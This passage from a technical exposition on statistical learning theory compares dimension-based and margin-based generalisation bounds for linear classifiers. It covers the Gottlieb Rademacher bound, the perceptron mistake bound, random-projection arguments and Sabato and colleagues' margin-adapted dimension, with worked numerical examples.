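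*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) warns against concluding that short weight vectors are easy to learn and long ones hard. Adding one fixed function to every member of a class leaves the class's Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the fixed function's agreement with random signs averages to zero. The weight vectors within distance 1 of some w₀ chosen before seeing the data are therefore no harder to learn than those within distance 1 of zero, even if w₀ has length 1,000. The difficulty depends on the size of the region that training can search, which is usually centred on zero but doesn't have to be.

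### A bound in terms of k and η

Gottlieb and colleagues turn the limit on w into a theorem. They consider the outputs w·x themselves, for all w of length at most 1, and not just their signs. Call this class F. If the n points have length at most 1 and their mean squared distance from some k-dimensional subspace T is at most η, then the Rademacher complexity of F on those points satisfies

R̂(F) ≤ 17√(k/n) + √(η/n).

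The ambient dimension d does not appear in the bound. The proof splits w·x into w·z + w·r, where z is the leading part of x and r is the tail. A single w chosen for the sum can do no better than two chosen separately, one for the leading parts and one for the tail parts, so the two complexities can be bounded separately and added.

For the tail parts, the largest value of w·v over unit vectors w is the length of v, so the complexity is 1/n times the expected length of Σ σᵢrᵢ, where the σᵢ are the random signs. The expected length is at most the square root of the expected squared length. The expected squared length is Σ|rᵢ|² ≤ nη, because every product σᵢσⱼ with i ≠ j averages to zero. So the complexity is at most √(nη)/n = √(η/n). This is the margin at which the tail can fit coin-flip labels, and the bound is exact when the tail parts are perpendicular.

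For the leading parts, only the projection of w onto T matters, and it lies in a k-dimensional ball of radius 1. We choose as many points in this ball as possible so that every two are more than t apart. Balls of radius t/2 around these points do not overlap and fit inside a ball of radius 1 + t/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 2/t)ᵏ chosen points, which is at most (3/t)ᵏ when t ≤ 1. Every point in the original ball is within t of a chosen point, since otherwise we could add it to the set, and moving w by t changes no output by more than t.

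A finite grid of this kind approximates the whole class, and Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of a finite set of functions. Dudley's chaining method applies the lemma on a series of grids with spacings 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and reaches each w through a chain of ever smaller steps. A step at spacing t costs an amount of order t·√(ln N(t)/n), where N(t) is the size of the grid. Adding up the steps gives

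12 ∫₀¹ √(k ln(3/t)/n) dt ≤ 17√(k/n),

because the integral of √(ln(3/t)) from 0 to 1 is about 1.416.

### The hinge-loss guarantee and the choice of k

To say something about prediction, Gottlieb and colleagues use the hinge loss, which charges an output u on a point with label y the amount max(0, 1 − yu). A wrong sign costs at least 1, so the expected hinge loss is an upper bound on the test error. Their corollary holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every w of length at most 1 and every subspace T, where k is the dimension of T and η is the residual of the sample:

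expected hinge loss ≤ average hinge loss on the sample + 34√(k/n) + 2√(η/n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

The factor of 2 in the Rademacher theorem turns 17 into 34. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, applying a function with slope at most L to the outputs multiplies the complexity by at most L. Bandeira and colleagues prove this by replacing one example's loss at a time. The hinge loss has slope at most 1, so moving from outputs to losses does not increase the complexity. Strictly, the last term should be twice as large, because the hinge loss can reach 2 here and the Rademacher theorem assumes values between 0 and 1.

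Training does not use the subspace T, and the corollary holds for all subspaces at once, so a researcher may choose T after seeing the sample. For each dimension k, PCA without centring finds the subspace with the smallest η, and this smallest η is the sum of the sample eigenvalues beyond the first k. A larger k lowers η but raises √(k/n). Gottlieb and colleagues describe finding the best compromise as choosing a PCA cutoff.

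They also consider training on the projected points z. Replacing x by z changes the hinge loss by at most |r|, so it changes the average loss by at most √η, or 0.1 in the example. A change this small can leave the error rate almost the same or raise it sharply. Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Storcheus (2015), in *Foundations of Coupled Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, draw four points in a plane whose two classes differ only along the direction of lower variance. PCA down to one dimension puts the classes on top of each other, so any classifier trained on the projected points has an error of at least one half. If the classes sit at +0.1 and −0.1 along the lost direction, the average hinge loss changes by no more than 0.1 while the error rate goes from zero to 50%. There are also reports that PCA improves accuracy, but Gottlieb and colleagues note that their bounds do not explain them.

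### Why k = 0 always wins

In the running example, 34√(k/n) is about 4.8, but no w in the class can have a hinge loss above 2. The term falls below 1 only when n exceeds 1,156k, or about 23,000 examples for k = 20.

Because of the constant 17, the theorem never improves on the bound that ignores low dimension. Large constants are common in learning theory and often leave the rate informative, but here the constant determines the best choice of k. The theorem allows T to be the origin alone, with k = 0. Every point has length at most 1, so η is then at most 1 and the bound becomes 1/√n, or 0.032. This is the standard bound based on length, which Bandeira and colleagues prove without mentioning dimension. For any k of 1 or more, 17√(k/n) alone is at least 17 times larger, so k = 0 always gives the smallest bound, whatever the spectrum of the data.

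Better constants could change this only slightly. By Khintchine's inequality, the expected length of Σ σᵢxᵢ is at least 1/√2 times the square root of Σ|xᵢ|². If all points have length 1, the complexity of F therefore lies between about 0.71/√n and 1/√n in any number of dimensions. With 1,000 such points, it is about 0.025 if they all lie on one line and 0.032 if they are all perpendicular to each other.

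The complexity of F depends on the total variance of the data, not on the number of directions that share it. Mohri and colleagues find the same dependence for a richer class, in which the learner applies a nonlinear mapping, runs PCA, keeps r directions and fits a linear rule of length at most 1. Their upper bound grows like the square root of the variance in the r retained directions, apart from logarithms and a term for the gap between the r-th eigenvalue and the next. They also show that for some samples the complexity is at least √(Λ/2n), where Λ is the cap on that variance. The number r does not appear separately in this lower bound.

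The reason is easy to see with the hinge loss. Since |w| and |x| are at most 1, w·x lies between −1 and 1, so the hinge loss is just 1 − y(w·x), with no flat part. The average loss on the sample is 1 − w·m̂, where m̂ is the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, and the expected loss is 1 − w·m, where m is the true mean of yx. The largest gap between the two losses over the whole class is the distance between m̂ and m. The expected square of this distance is at most 1/n in any dimension, so the gap is typically no more than 0.032. The corollary's bound on this gap, which is the error in estimating a mean, is 4.8.

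### What a margin does to the bound

The margin still affects the corollary of Gottlieb and colleagues through the hinge loss. They write that a linear classifier generalises well "regardless of the ambient dimension N or the separation margin" when k and η are small, and γ does not appear in their formulas. However, the hinge loss measures outputs on a scale of 1, so a classifier with a small margin has a high loss. If y(w·x) = 0.1 for every training point, w makes no training errors, but its average hinge loss is 0.9, so the corollary cannot put its test error below 90%.

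An error bound for such a classifier needs a loss that drops to zero at the margin γ. The ramp loss, which Bandeira and colleagues also call the margin loss, is 1 for a wrong label, falls in a straight line as y(w·x) rises from 0 to γ, and is 0 beyond that. Its slope is 1/γ, so the contraction lemma multiplies the complexity by 1/γ:

test error ≤ average ramp loss on the sample + (2/γ)·R̂(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

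Mohri and colleagues use the same inequality with the fraction of training points inside the margin in place of the average ramp loss. With the bound on R̂(F) from Gottlieb and colleagues, the complexity term becomes

(34/γ)√(k/n) + (2/γ)√(η/n).

At γ = 0.1 the tail adds an acceptable 0.06 to the bound. Its contribution reaches 1 at γ = 0.0063, which is within about a factor of two of the margin at which the tail can actually fit random labels, so this part of the bound is fairly tight.

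The leading directions contribute 48, and that number grows without limit as γ shrinks. But halfspaces in 20 dimensions have a complexity of at most 0.44 on 1,000 points at any margin. The bound grows because it is derived from the outputs w·x/γ, which are unlimited, and does not use the fact that the loss never exceeds 1. Sabato and colleagues use this limit on the loss to prove a bound in which the k term does not grow as γ shrinks.

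### Where the trade-off pays

For some losses, trading k against η gives a real gain even at unit scale. *Local Rademacher complexities* (2005) develops the idea that a method which minimises the training loss ends up close to the best function in the class, so the bound need not cover distant functions. This requires a loss for which any function with close to the best loss is also a small squared distance from the best function. The squared loss (w·x − y)² has this property when the outputs are bounded.

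Suppose the search is confined to functions whose mean squared output is at most r. The complexity is then at most

√( (2/n) Σ min(r, λᵢ) ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the uncentred covariance matrix. A direction with a large variance now counts only as r. If the data occupy exactly k directions, the complexity is at most √(2kr/n), and the radius at which this equals r itself is 2k/n. That radius sets the rate, so the excess loss shrinks like k/n and not like √(k/n). With a tail, the excess loss is at most a constant times

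min over k of [ k/n + √(η/n) ],

plus a confidence term of order 1/n, where η is again the sum of the sample eigenvalues beyond the first k.

The table compares the two formulas for 1,000 examples when 99% of the squared length is split equally among 20 directions and the remaining 1% is in the tail.

| k | η | Complexity bound of Gottlieb and colleagues | k/n + √(η/n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
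| 0 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 1.72 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 2.41 | 0.023 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 3.40 | 0.043 |

The value in the last column is lowest at the true dimension, although the improvement over k = 0 is modest at this sample size. With 100,000 examples, the value is 0.0005 at k = 20 and 0.0032 at k = 0, a sixfold difference. If the eigenvalues decay exponentially, the rate is of order (log n)/n, compared with 1/√n when k = 0.

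These figures leave out the constant, which is large. The general theorem behind the rate contains a factor of 705, although according to the remark beside it there is no reason to think the constants are optimal. The result also bounds only the excess loss over the best w of length at most 1. If that w separates the classes with outputs of ±0.1, its squared loss is 0.81, so we can again infer little from a small excess about the error rate when the margin is small.

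## Does the margin explain the same success in another way?

The bound with k = 0 uses the lengths of the points and ignores how many directions they occupy. Combined with the ramp loss, it limits the test error of any w that labels every training point correctly with margin γ, for a γ chosen in advance, to

2/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

With γ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is 76% for 1,000 examples and 7.6% for 100,000. The formula contains neither k nor d, so it applies equally to images that vary in all 10,000 directions. A wide gap between the classes could therefore explain the success of linear classifiers even if the data had no low-dimensional structure. This explanation goes back to the perceptron.

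### The perceptron's mistake bound

The perceptron starts from w = 0 and takes the examples one at a time. It predicts the sign of w·x, and after each mistake it adds yx to w. In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that if the points have length at most 1 and some unit vector v separates them with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes. The proof compares two estimates of the length of w after M mistakes, and *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives it in a few lines.

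Each mistake adds y(v·x) to v·w, and this is at least γ. After M mistakes v·w is at least Mγ, and since v has length 1, |w| is at least Mγ too. On the other hand,

|w + yx|² = |w|² + 2y(w·x) + |x|² ≤ |w|² + 1,

because y(w·x) is zero or negative whenever the perceptron makes a mistake. So |w|² grows by at most 1 each time, and |w| is at most √M. Together these give Mγ ≤ √M, or M ≤ 1/γ².

With a margin of γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of examples or coordinates. Mohri and Rostamizadeh show that if no hyperplane separates the classes, the limit becomes (1/γ + √H)², where H is the sum of the hinge losses, max(0, 1 − y(u·x)/γ), of any unit vector u over the examples the perceptron got wrong. With H = 50, the limit is 291 mistakes.

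The leave-one-out argument turns mistakes into test error. Let the perceptron cycle through n + 1 separable examples until it completes a pass without a mistake. Removing an example that never caused an update changes none of the steps, and the final w labels that example correctly. Only the examples that caused an update can be leave-one-out mistakes, and there are at most 1/γ² of them, so

expected test error ≤ 1/(γ²(n + 1)) ≈ 10%.

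This is the bound for data in a subspace, k/(n + 1), with 1/γ² in place of k.

As with the bound from dimension, nobody knew for decades whether this guarantee also holds with high confidence for a single sample. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) proved that it does. With probability 1 − δ, the cycling perceptron and the maximum-margin separator both have a test error of order 1/(γ²n) + log(1/δ)/n. No learning method can guarantee an error of lower order than min(d, 1/γ²)/n for separable data, so the rate is the best possible when 1/γ² is below d.

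### 1/γ² as a number of dimensions

The mistake bound also limits the number of labellings. Run the perceptron once through n fixed points and write down the positions where it errs. Anyone who knows these positions can replay the run and recover every label, so two different labellings must have different lists of mistakes. A labelling that some hyperplane achieves with margin γ has at most 1/γ² positions on its list. The number of such labellings is therefore at most

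(n choose 0) + (n choose 1) + … + (n choose 1/γ²),

which is almost Cover's formula with 1/γ² in place of d. For 1,000 points and γ = 0.1 it comes to about 2⁴⁶⁵. Coin-flip labels thus have at most one chance in 2⁵³⁵ of being separable with that margin, even in 10,000 dimensions, where some hyperplane fits all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings. The restriction is real but weaker than that of a 20-dimensional subspace, which allows 2¹³³.

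Shattering can also be defined with a margin, by requiring halfspaces to produce every labelling of a set of points with margin at least γ. If the points have length at most 1 and d is at least 1/γ², the largest such set has 1/γ² points. To build one, take 1/γ² perpendicular unit vectors and let w be their sum with weights +γ or −γ, chosen to match the desired labels. Then w has length 1 and labels every point correctly with margin exactly γ. No larger set works, because the averaging argument already used for the tail shows that some labelling of any n such points has margin at most 1/√n. Learning theorists call this largest size the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ.

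The same calculation shows how large a margin must be before it is evidence that the labels are related to the data. A thousand perpendicular points of length 1 can be separated with a margin of 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032 however they are labelled, and random labels rarely allow a much larger margin on any thousand points of length at most 1. A margin of 0.03 on 1,000 images in 10,000 dimensions is therefore no evidence that the labels are related to the images. If the images lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, random labels can almost never be separated at all, so even a margin of 0.001 is informative, but only because the dimension is low.

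### Bounds for every classifier with a large margin

The 1/(γ²n) rate applies to two particular training rules. A researcher who finds a separator by another method needs a bound that holds for every w at once, which is harder to prove.

Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor published the first such bound in 1999. Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson published the Rademacher bound used at the start in 2002, which also allows some training points to lie inside the margin. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) gave the next improvement for separable data, and *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) closed the remaining gap. The table gives the leading term of each bound at γ = 0.1 when all training points have at least that margin. It omits constants and confidence terms, so the numbers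 are useful for comparing the rates but are not guarantees.

| Result | Leading term | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor | ln²(n)/(γ²n) | 4.8 | 0.13 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | 1/(γ√n) | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Grønlund and colleagues | ln(n)/(γ²n) | 0.69 | 0.012 |
| Larsen and Schalburg | ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) | 0.33 | 0.008 |
| Hanneke and Kontorovich, for the perceptron and the maximum-margin rule only | 1/(γ²n) | 0.10 | 0.001 |

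None of these terms contains d. Grønlund and colleagues point out that their bound holds even in infinitely many dimensions. This matters for kernels, functions that compute inner products between transformed points without computing the transformation. The popular Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinite-dimensional space, where VC bounds give no guarantee, yet classifiers trained with it often predict well.

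The logarithm in Larsen and Schalburg's rate cannot be removed, because Grønlund and colleagues had already proved a matching lower bound. A small example with 20,000 points shows where it comes from. Each point is the sum of one shared direction and one private direction, scaled to length 1, and all are labelled +1. If 100,000 examples are drawn uniformly from these points, about 135 of the points never appear. A w with weight 0.1414 on the shared direction and −0.142 on each of the private directions of 48 unseen points has length within the limit of 1 and gives every training point a margin of 0.1. But it mislabels those 48 points, so its error is 0.24%, more than the 0.1% given by 1/(γ²n). With suitable numbers of points, the same construction produces the full logarithmic factor.

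No sensible training method would return that w. The maximum-margin separator puts positive weight on the shared direction and labels all 20,000 points correctly. A bound that holds for every large-margin classifier must also cover that w, whereas the bounds for the perceptron and the maximum-margin rule need not.

When some training points fall inside the margin, Larsen and Schalburg's bound starts from their fraction, L, and adds

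√( L·ln(e/L)/(γ²n) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n),

again up to a constant and confidence terms. If 5% of 100,000 training points have a margin below 0.1, the addition is about 0.022. The formula matches the lower bound for every value of L, so no further improvement is possible beyond constants for a bound that depends only on γ, n, L and δ. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) likewise describes the result as asymptotically tight.

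### Why a margin makes a few dimensions enough

The proofs by Grønlund and colleagues and by Larsen and Schalburg reduce a large-margin problem to a low-dimensional one. They use a random matrix A with q rows and d columns, whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/q, and replace each point x by Ax, which has only q coordinates. The inner product of Aw and Ax equals w·x on average, and the probability that the two differ by more than t is at most about exp(−t²q/c), where c is a constant. This bound is a form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and does not depend on d.

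If w is a unit vector and x is a point of length 1 with y(w·x) = 0.1, then after projection to q dimensions the product still averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 1/√q. The point ends up on the wrong side of the hyperplane with probability about 16% in 100 dimensions, 2.3% in 400 dimensions, and below 0.1% in 1,000 dimensions. Points further from the hyperplane are less likely to cross it. The matrix A was chosen without looking at the data, so almost any random projection works.

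The proof then rounds Aw to a grid with spacing 1/√q. Only about e^{cq} grid vectors are short enough to matter, so a class with infinitely many members has become a finite one. Suppose a fixed classifier has a true error of ε. It labels n random examples correctly with probability at most e^{−εn}. Adding up this probability over all the grid vectors shows that, with high probability, none of them fits the sample unless its error is of order q/n or less. The projection and rounding also push some points across the boundary, which costs another exp(−γ²q/c). The total is of order

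q/n + exp(−γ²q/c).

Increasing the number of dimensions q raises the first term and lowers the second. When q is of order ln(γ²n)/γ², the second term falls to 1/(γ²n) and the sum is of order ln(γ²n)/(γ²n).

If some training points violate the margin, this argument gives too loose a bound. Larsen and Schalburg noticed that points cross the boundary in both the training sample and the distribution, and that the two effects mostly cancel. For points of length 1, the probability of crossing depends only on y(w·x), because rotating a Gaussian matrix doesn't change its distribution. The difference between sample and distribution then reduces to a Rademacher complexity, which the contraction lemma bounds, so a smaller q suffices.

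Others had used random projection earlier to explain why large margins make learning easy. Arriaga and Vempala (2006), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, showed that the number of examples needed to learn a halfspace with a large margin does not depend on the number of attributes. Blum's survey, *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection* (2006), gives the general theorem. If the whole distribution is separable with margin γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a random projection to a number of dimensions of order (1/γ²)·log(1/(εδ)) leaves all but a fraction ε of it separable with margin γ/2. Blum concludes that such a problem is really only "O(1/γ²)-dimensional".

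The examples themselves can also supply the few directions. Blum gives a result from joint work with Balcan and Vempala: among any

(8/ε)·(1/γ² + ln(1/δ))

random examples, the span contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, a vector that classifies all but a fraction ε of the distribution with margin γ/2. To see why, let v be the true separator and u the part of v perpendicular to the examples drawn so far. If |u·x| is at most γ/2 for nearly all x, dropping u costs at most half the margin, and what remains of v lies in the span. Otherwise the next example has a fair chance of satisfying |u·x| > γ/2. Adding that example to the span shortens u, reducing |u|² by more than γ²/4. Since |u|² starts at 1 or less, this can happen at most 4/γ² times.

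*Kernels as Features* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2006) uses this idea to turn a kernel's implicit space, whatever its dimension, into about 1/γ² explicit features, up to logarithmic factors, by evaluating the kernel on random unlabelled examples. Blum describes a simpler version that uses more features, in which each feature of x is its similarity to one randomly drawn reference point.

A large margin thus implies a kind of low dimension, but it is a property of the classification task rather than of the data alone. The data may occupy all 10,000 directions, yet after projection onto nearly any random subspace of a few hundred dimensions, a linear classifier can still label most of the points correctly. In the subspace account, the points themselves lie in T, and a hyperplane in T can reproduce any linear labelling of them, even one with a negligible margin.

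### Four combinations of dimension and margin

Either property can occur without the other. The table shows the two leave-one-out bounds for four kinds of data, each with d = 10,000 and n = 1,000.

| Data | k | γ | Bound from dimension, k/(n + 1) | Bound from margin, 1/(γ²(n + 1)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few dimensions, tiny margin | 20 | 0.001 | 2% | none |
| Many dimensions, large margin | 10,000 | 0.1 | none | 10% |
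| Few dimensions, large margin | 20 | 0.1 | 2% | 10% |
| Many dimensions, margin no better than for coin flips | 10,000 | 0.03 | none | none |

Data can have few dimensions and still have a tiny margin. Suppose the first of the 20 coordinates is 0.001 for one class and −0.001 for the other, and the other 19 are unrelated to the label. Those 19 coordinates almost certainly cannot separate 1,000 points. Whatever weights a classifier gives them, they fail to help on at least one training point, so no margin exceeds 0.001. The perceptron's mistake limit is then a million, which is useless with 1,000 examples, while the dimension bound still guarantees 2%. The margin is this small largely because of how the coordinates are scaled. If we divide the other 19 by 1,000 and rescale all the points to length at most 1, the margin becomes 0.7. The dimension bound does not change, because halfspaces can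 produce the same labellings before and after.

Data can fill many dimensions and still have a large margin. Suppose 1,000 training points of length 1 lie in 10,000 dimensions. The first coordinate is +0.1 or −0.1 according to the label, and the rest of each point's length is spread evenly at random over the other 9,999 directions. The first direction holds only 1% of the total variance. The points are in general position, so a hyperplane could fit any labels and the dimension bound gives no guarantee. The margin bound gives 10%, but the actual error can be far lower. With the simplest rule, w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, the first weight is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, while the other weights together have a length of about 31. On a new point, the first coordinate contributes 10 in the right direction and the other 9,999 contribute noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the rule essentially never makes a mistake.

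The bound is loose here because it must also hold for harder data with the same margin. For example, a hundred perpendicular unit vectors can be separated with margin 0.1 however they are labelled. If most of them are rare, as in the construction of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, a learner with 1,000 examples will not see many of them, and its error will be of the order of 100/1,000 whatever method it uses.

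When the data have both properties, both bounds hold for the maximum-margin separator, so the smaller one applies. In 20 dimensions, the margin gives the smaller bound only if it exceeds 1/√20 ≈ 0.22. At a margin of γ = 0.5, for instance, the margin bound is 0.4% and the dimension bound is 2%.

Data spread evenly in all directions and labelled by a random hyperplane have neither property. In 10,000 dimensions, about 8% of such points, scaled to length 1, lie within 0.001 of that hyperplane. The training sample still has a separator with a margin of about 0.03, because 1,000 nearly perpendicular points can be separated with about that margin however they are labelled. The rule w = Σ yᵢxᵢ has a test error of about 42% on these data.

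Better methods cannot fix this, because Philip Long proved in 1995 that any learner needs a number of examples of order d/ε + (1/ε)·log(1/δ) to reach error ε with failure probability δ, even when it knows that the points are spread uniformly. The lower bounds of Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and their colleagues are weaker because they rely on a distribution designed to be difficult. In *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012), Balcan and Long proved a matching upper bound for every centred distribution whose density has a concave logarithm, a family that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex sets. On such data, any halfspace consistent with a number of examples of this order reaches error ε with the same failure probability. For the Bayes-optimal rule on Gaussian data, the constant multiplying d/ε is 0.4417, so an error of 1% takes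 about 440,000 examples when d = 10,000.

Even so, a large margin helps a little in any number of dimensions. Blum shows that if the data have margin γ, a halfspace chosen at random, and reversed if it points away from the true separator, has an average error of at most ½ − γ/π. At γ = 0.1 this is 46.8%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, can build on this advantage, but the advantage disappears as γ shrinks to zero.

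### Is a short weight vector the reason?

When the outputs on the training points must have size at least 1, a large margin is equivalent to a short w. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that shifting a class of functions leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, which counts against the idea that short weight vectors generalise because they are simple.

Suppose a researcher fixes a w₀ of length 1,000 before seeing the sample, perhaps by training on other data. She then finds a w within distance 10 of w₀ that classifies every training point correctly, with an output of at least 1 in absolute value. By the same argument, the Rademacher bound on her test error is 20/√n plus the confidence term, the same as for a margin of 0.1, even though the margin of w in the usual sense may be as small as 0.001.

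Other kinds of bound behave the same way. Ebtekar and colleagues note that reversing the output of every classifier in a class on some fixed set of inputs leaves the class's VC dimension unchanged, because the class can still produce as many labellings. David McAllester used the PAC-Bayes technique to prove a margin bound in 2003. PAC-Bayes bounds compare a distribution over classifiers chosen after seeing the data with one chosen before, and shifting both distributions in the same way leaves this comparison unchanged.

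The argument is correct as a claim about the theorems, and it rules out the length of w as an independent cause. An observed margin is still evidence, because the centre at zero was fixed before anyone saw the labels, and the probability that coin-flip labels on 1,000 points allow a margin of 0.1 is less than 2⁻⁵³⁵. When real labels do allow it, the relation between the labels and the data is unusually favourable, and the margin bounds turn this into a limit on the test error. The bounds do not explain why real labels should have such a separator near zero.

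Zero is also a reasonable choice when nothing is known beforehand, because it is the only centre that favours no direction: a ball around zero stays the same when the data are rotated. The usual choice for plain linear classifiers is therefore less arbitrary than the general argument might suggest. But a researcher who has useful weights from an earlier task would do better to measure distance from those.

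Experiments with neural networks give some further reason for caution about the margin explanation. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) reports training ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs under many settings. Neither the margin of the outputs nor the norm of the weights correlated well with the generalisation gap, even though the norm was measured from the initial weights rather than from zero. However, this is weak evidence about linear classifiers. In a network of this kind, one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing any prediction, so the weight norm is a poor measure of what the network computes. A linear classifier's weights cannot be rescaled in this way once the size of its outputs is fixed.

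## Can dimension and margin be combined in one measure?

Taking the smaller of the dimension and margin bounds amounts to measuring difficulty by the smaller of d and B²/γ², where B² is the mean squared length of the points. This can still greatly overestimate the difficulty, because one part of the spectrum can inflate d while another part inflates B²/γ².

Sabato and colleagues give an example with 1,001 independent coordinates. The first has variance 1,000 and each of the others has variance 0.001. The mean squared length is 1,000 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 1,001, so at a margin of γ = 1 the dimension and the mean squared length divided by γ² are both 1,001. Almost all of the squared length comes from the first coordinate, which is only one of the 1,001 dimensions. We can therefore count the first coordinate as one dimension, whatever its variance, and measure the others by their mean squared length,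 which is 1. At γ = 1 this adds one more dimension, for a total of 2.

### The margin-adapted dimension

Sabato and colleagues turn this way of counting into a definition. The margin-adapted dimension k_γ is the smallest k for which the variance beyond the first k directions is at most γ²k:

k_γ = min { k : λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + … + λ_d ≤ γ²k }.

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the uncentred covariance matrix, the average of xxᵀ. In the example, k = 0 fails because the eigenvalues sum to 1,001, which is more than 0. k = 1 succeeds because the remaining eigenvalues sum to exactly 1, so k₁ = 1.

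Apart from rounding, k_γ never exceeds either of the older measures, d and B²/γ². It is at most d because no variance remains beyond d directions, and at most B²/γ² because the total variance B² is at most γ²k once k reaches that value. The condition doesn't include the variances of the leading directions, so k_γ can be finite even when some of them are infinite.

Write η_k for the variance beyond the first k directions, which is the residual of the best k-dimensional subspace. Then k_γ is within a factor of two of the smallest value of

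k + η_k/γ²

over all k. At k = k_γ the second term is at most k_γ, so the sum is at most 2k_γ. In the other direction, if k′ is any such sum rounded up, the variance beyond k′ directions is at most η_k ≤ γ²k′, so k_γ ≤ k′. The margin-adapted dimension therefore makes the same trade between k and η as the bound of Gottlieb and colleagues, but it charges for the tail in units of γ².

Many spectra have no sharp drop that would suggest a value of k. If λᵢ = 1/i², for example, the variance beyond the first k directions is about 1/k, so the condition becomes 1/k ≤ γ²k, or k ≥ 1/γ. For γ = 0.1, the variance beyond nine directions is 0.105, above the allowed 0.09, and the variance beyond ten is 0.095, below the allowed 0.10. So k_γ = 10, while B²/γ² is about 165. For γ = 0.01, k_γ is 100 and B²/γ² is about 16,400.

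The next table applies the formula to images with d = 10,000 and squared length 1, where 20 directions share 99% of the squared length equally and the other 9,980 share the remaining 1%.

| Margin γ | Smaller of d and 1/γ² | k_γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 11 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 5,006 |

At a margin of 0.1, k_γ is close to 20, the number of dimensions that matter. At 0.001, the tail adds about 5,000 dimensions despite its low variance, because a classifier allowed such a small margin can use the noise in the pixels to fit labels. *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning* (Sabato, Srebro and Tishby, 2010) bounds how fast the dimension grows as the margin shrinks, showing that multiplying the margin by a factor α below 1 raises k_γ to at most 2k_γ/α² + 1.

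### How many examples suffice

The guarantee concerns a family of learning rules called margin-error minimisation. The margin error of w is the fraction of points with y(w·x) ≤ γ, so it counts correct labels with too small an output as mistakes. A margin-error minimiser returns some w of length at most 1 with the smallest possible margin error on the sample. Sabato and colleagues prove that, for every distribution, its test error exceeds the best margin error that any such w achieves on the distribution by at most ε, given a number of examples of order

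k_γ/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. For the images and n = 1,000, the square root of k_γ/n is 0.13 at γ = 0.1 and 0.32 at γ = 0.01. The same calculation with the smaller of d and 1/γ² gives 0.32 and 3.2. These figures leave out the constant, which the theorem does not specify.

The proof uses the ramp loss, which depends on w·x/γ only after clipping it to between 0 and 1. It splits w into a part a in the tail directions and a part b in the k leading directions, then keeps the limit |a| ≤ 1 but lets b have any length. A bound for this larger class also covers the original one. Letting b have any length also removes γ from the leading part, because dividing b by γ leaves the set of possible b unchanged. The clipping keeps the outputs bounded even though b is not.

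The next step is to count how many functions are needed to approximate every function in the class to within t on the sample. For the tail part, the logarithm of this number is at most of order η/(γ²t²), which follows from the length of a random signed sum of the tail vectors. For the leading part, it is of order k·ln(1/t), because k-dimensional linear functions have pseudo-dimension k. The pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions.

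The two parts do not separate at once, because the clipping acts on their sum. Sabato and colleagues therefore fix the tail function f and define the contribution of the leading part as the clipped sum minus f. They show that these contributions still have pseudo-dimension at most k, and that moving f by t moves the set of possible contributions by at most t. The two logarithms then simply add. Chaining then gives a Rademacher complexity of at most a constant times

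(1/√n) · ( 1 + √k + √η · ln(2n)/γ ).

Only the tail term contains γ, so the leading term does not grow as γ shrinks, whereas it does in the bound derived from Gottlieb and colleagues. The logarithm appears because each of the roughly ln(2n) scales in the chain contributes the same amount to the tail term.

A shorter argument in the 2010 paper bounds the number m of points that linear functions can shatter with margin γ, assuming that every point lies within a distance r of some k-dimensional subspace. For each labelling y of a shattered set, some w of length at most 1 has outputs γy. The leading directions, together with an offset, can produce only a (k + 1)-dimensional set of output vectors. Projecting y perpendicular to that set leaves a vector with a mean squared length of m − k − 1 over random labellings, and the tail alone must produce it. By the calculation that bounded the margin on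 coin-flip labels, the tail can do this only if

γ(m − k − 1) ≤ r√m.

Sabato and colleagues solve for m and obtain m ≤ (3/2)(r²/γ² + k + 1). For k = 20, r = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the inequality they started from allows at most 26 points, compared with 100 for data of length 1 without the subspace assumption.

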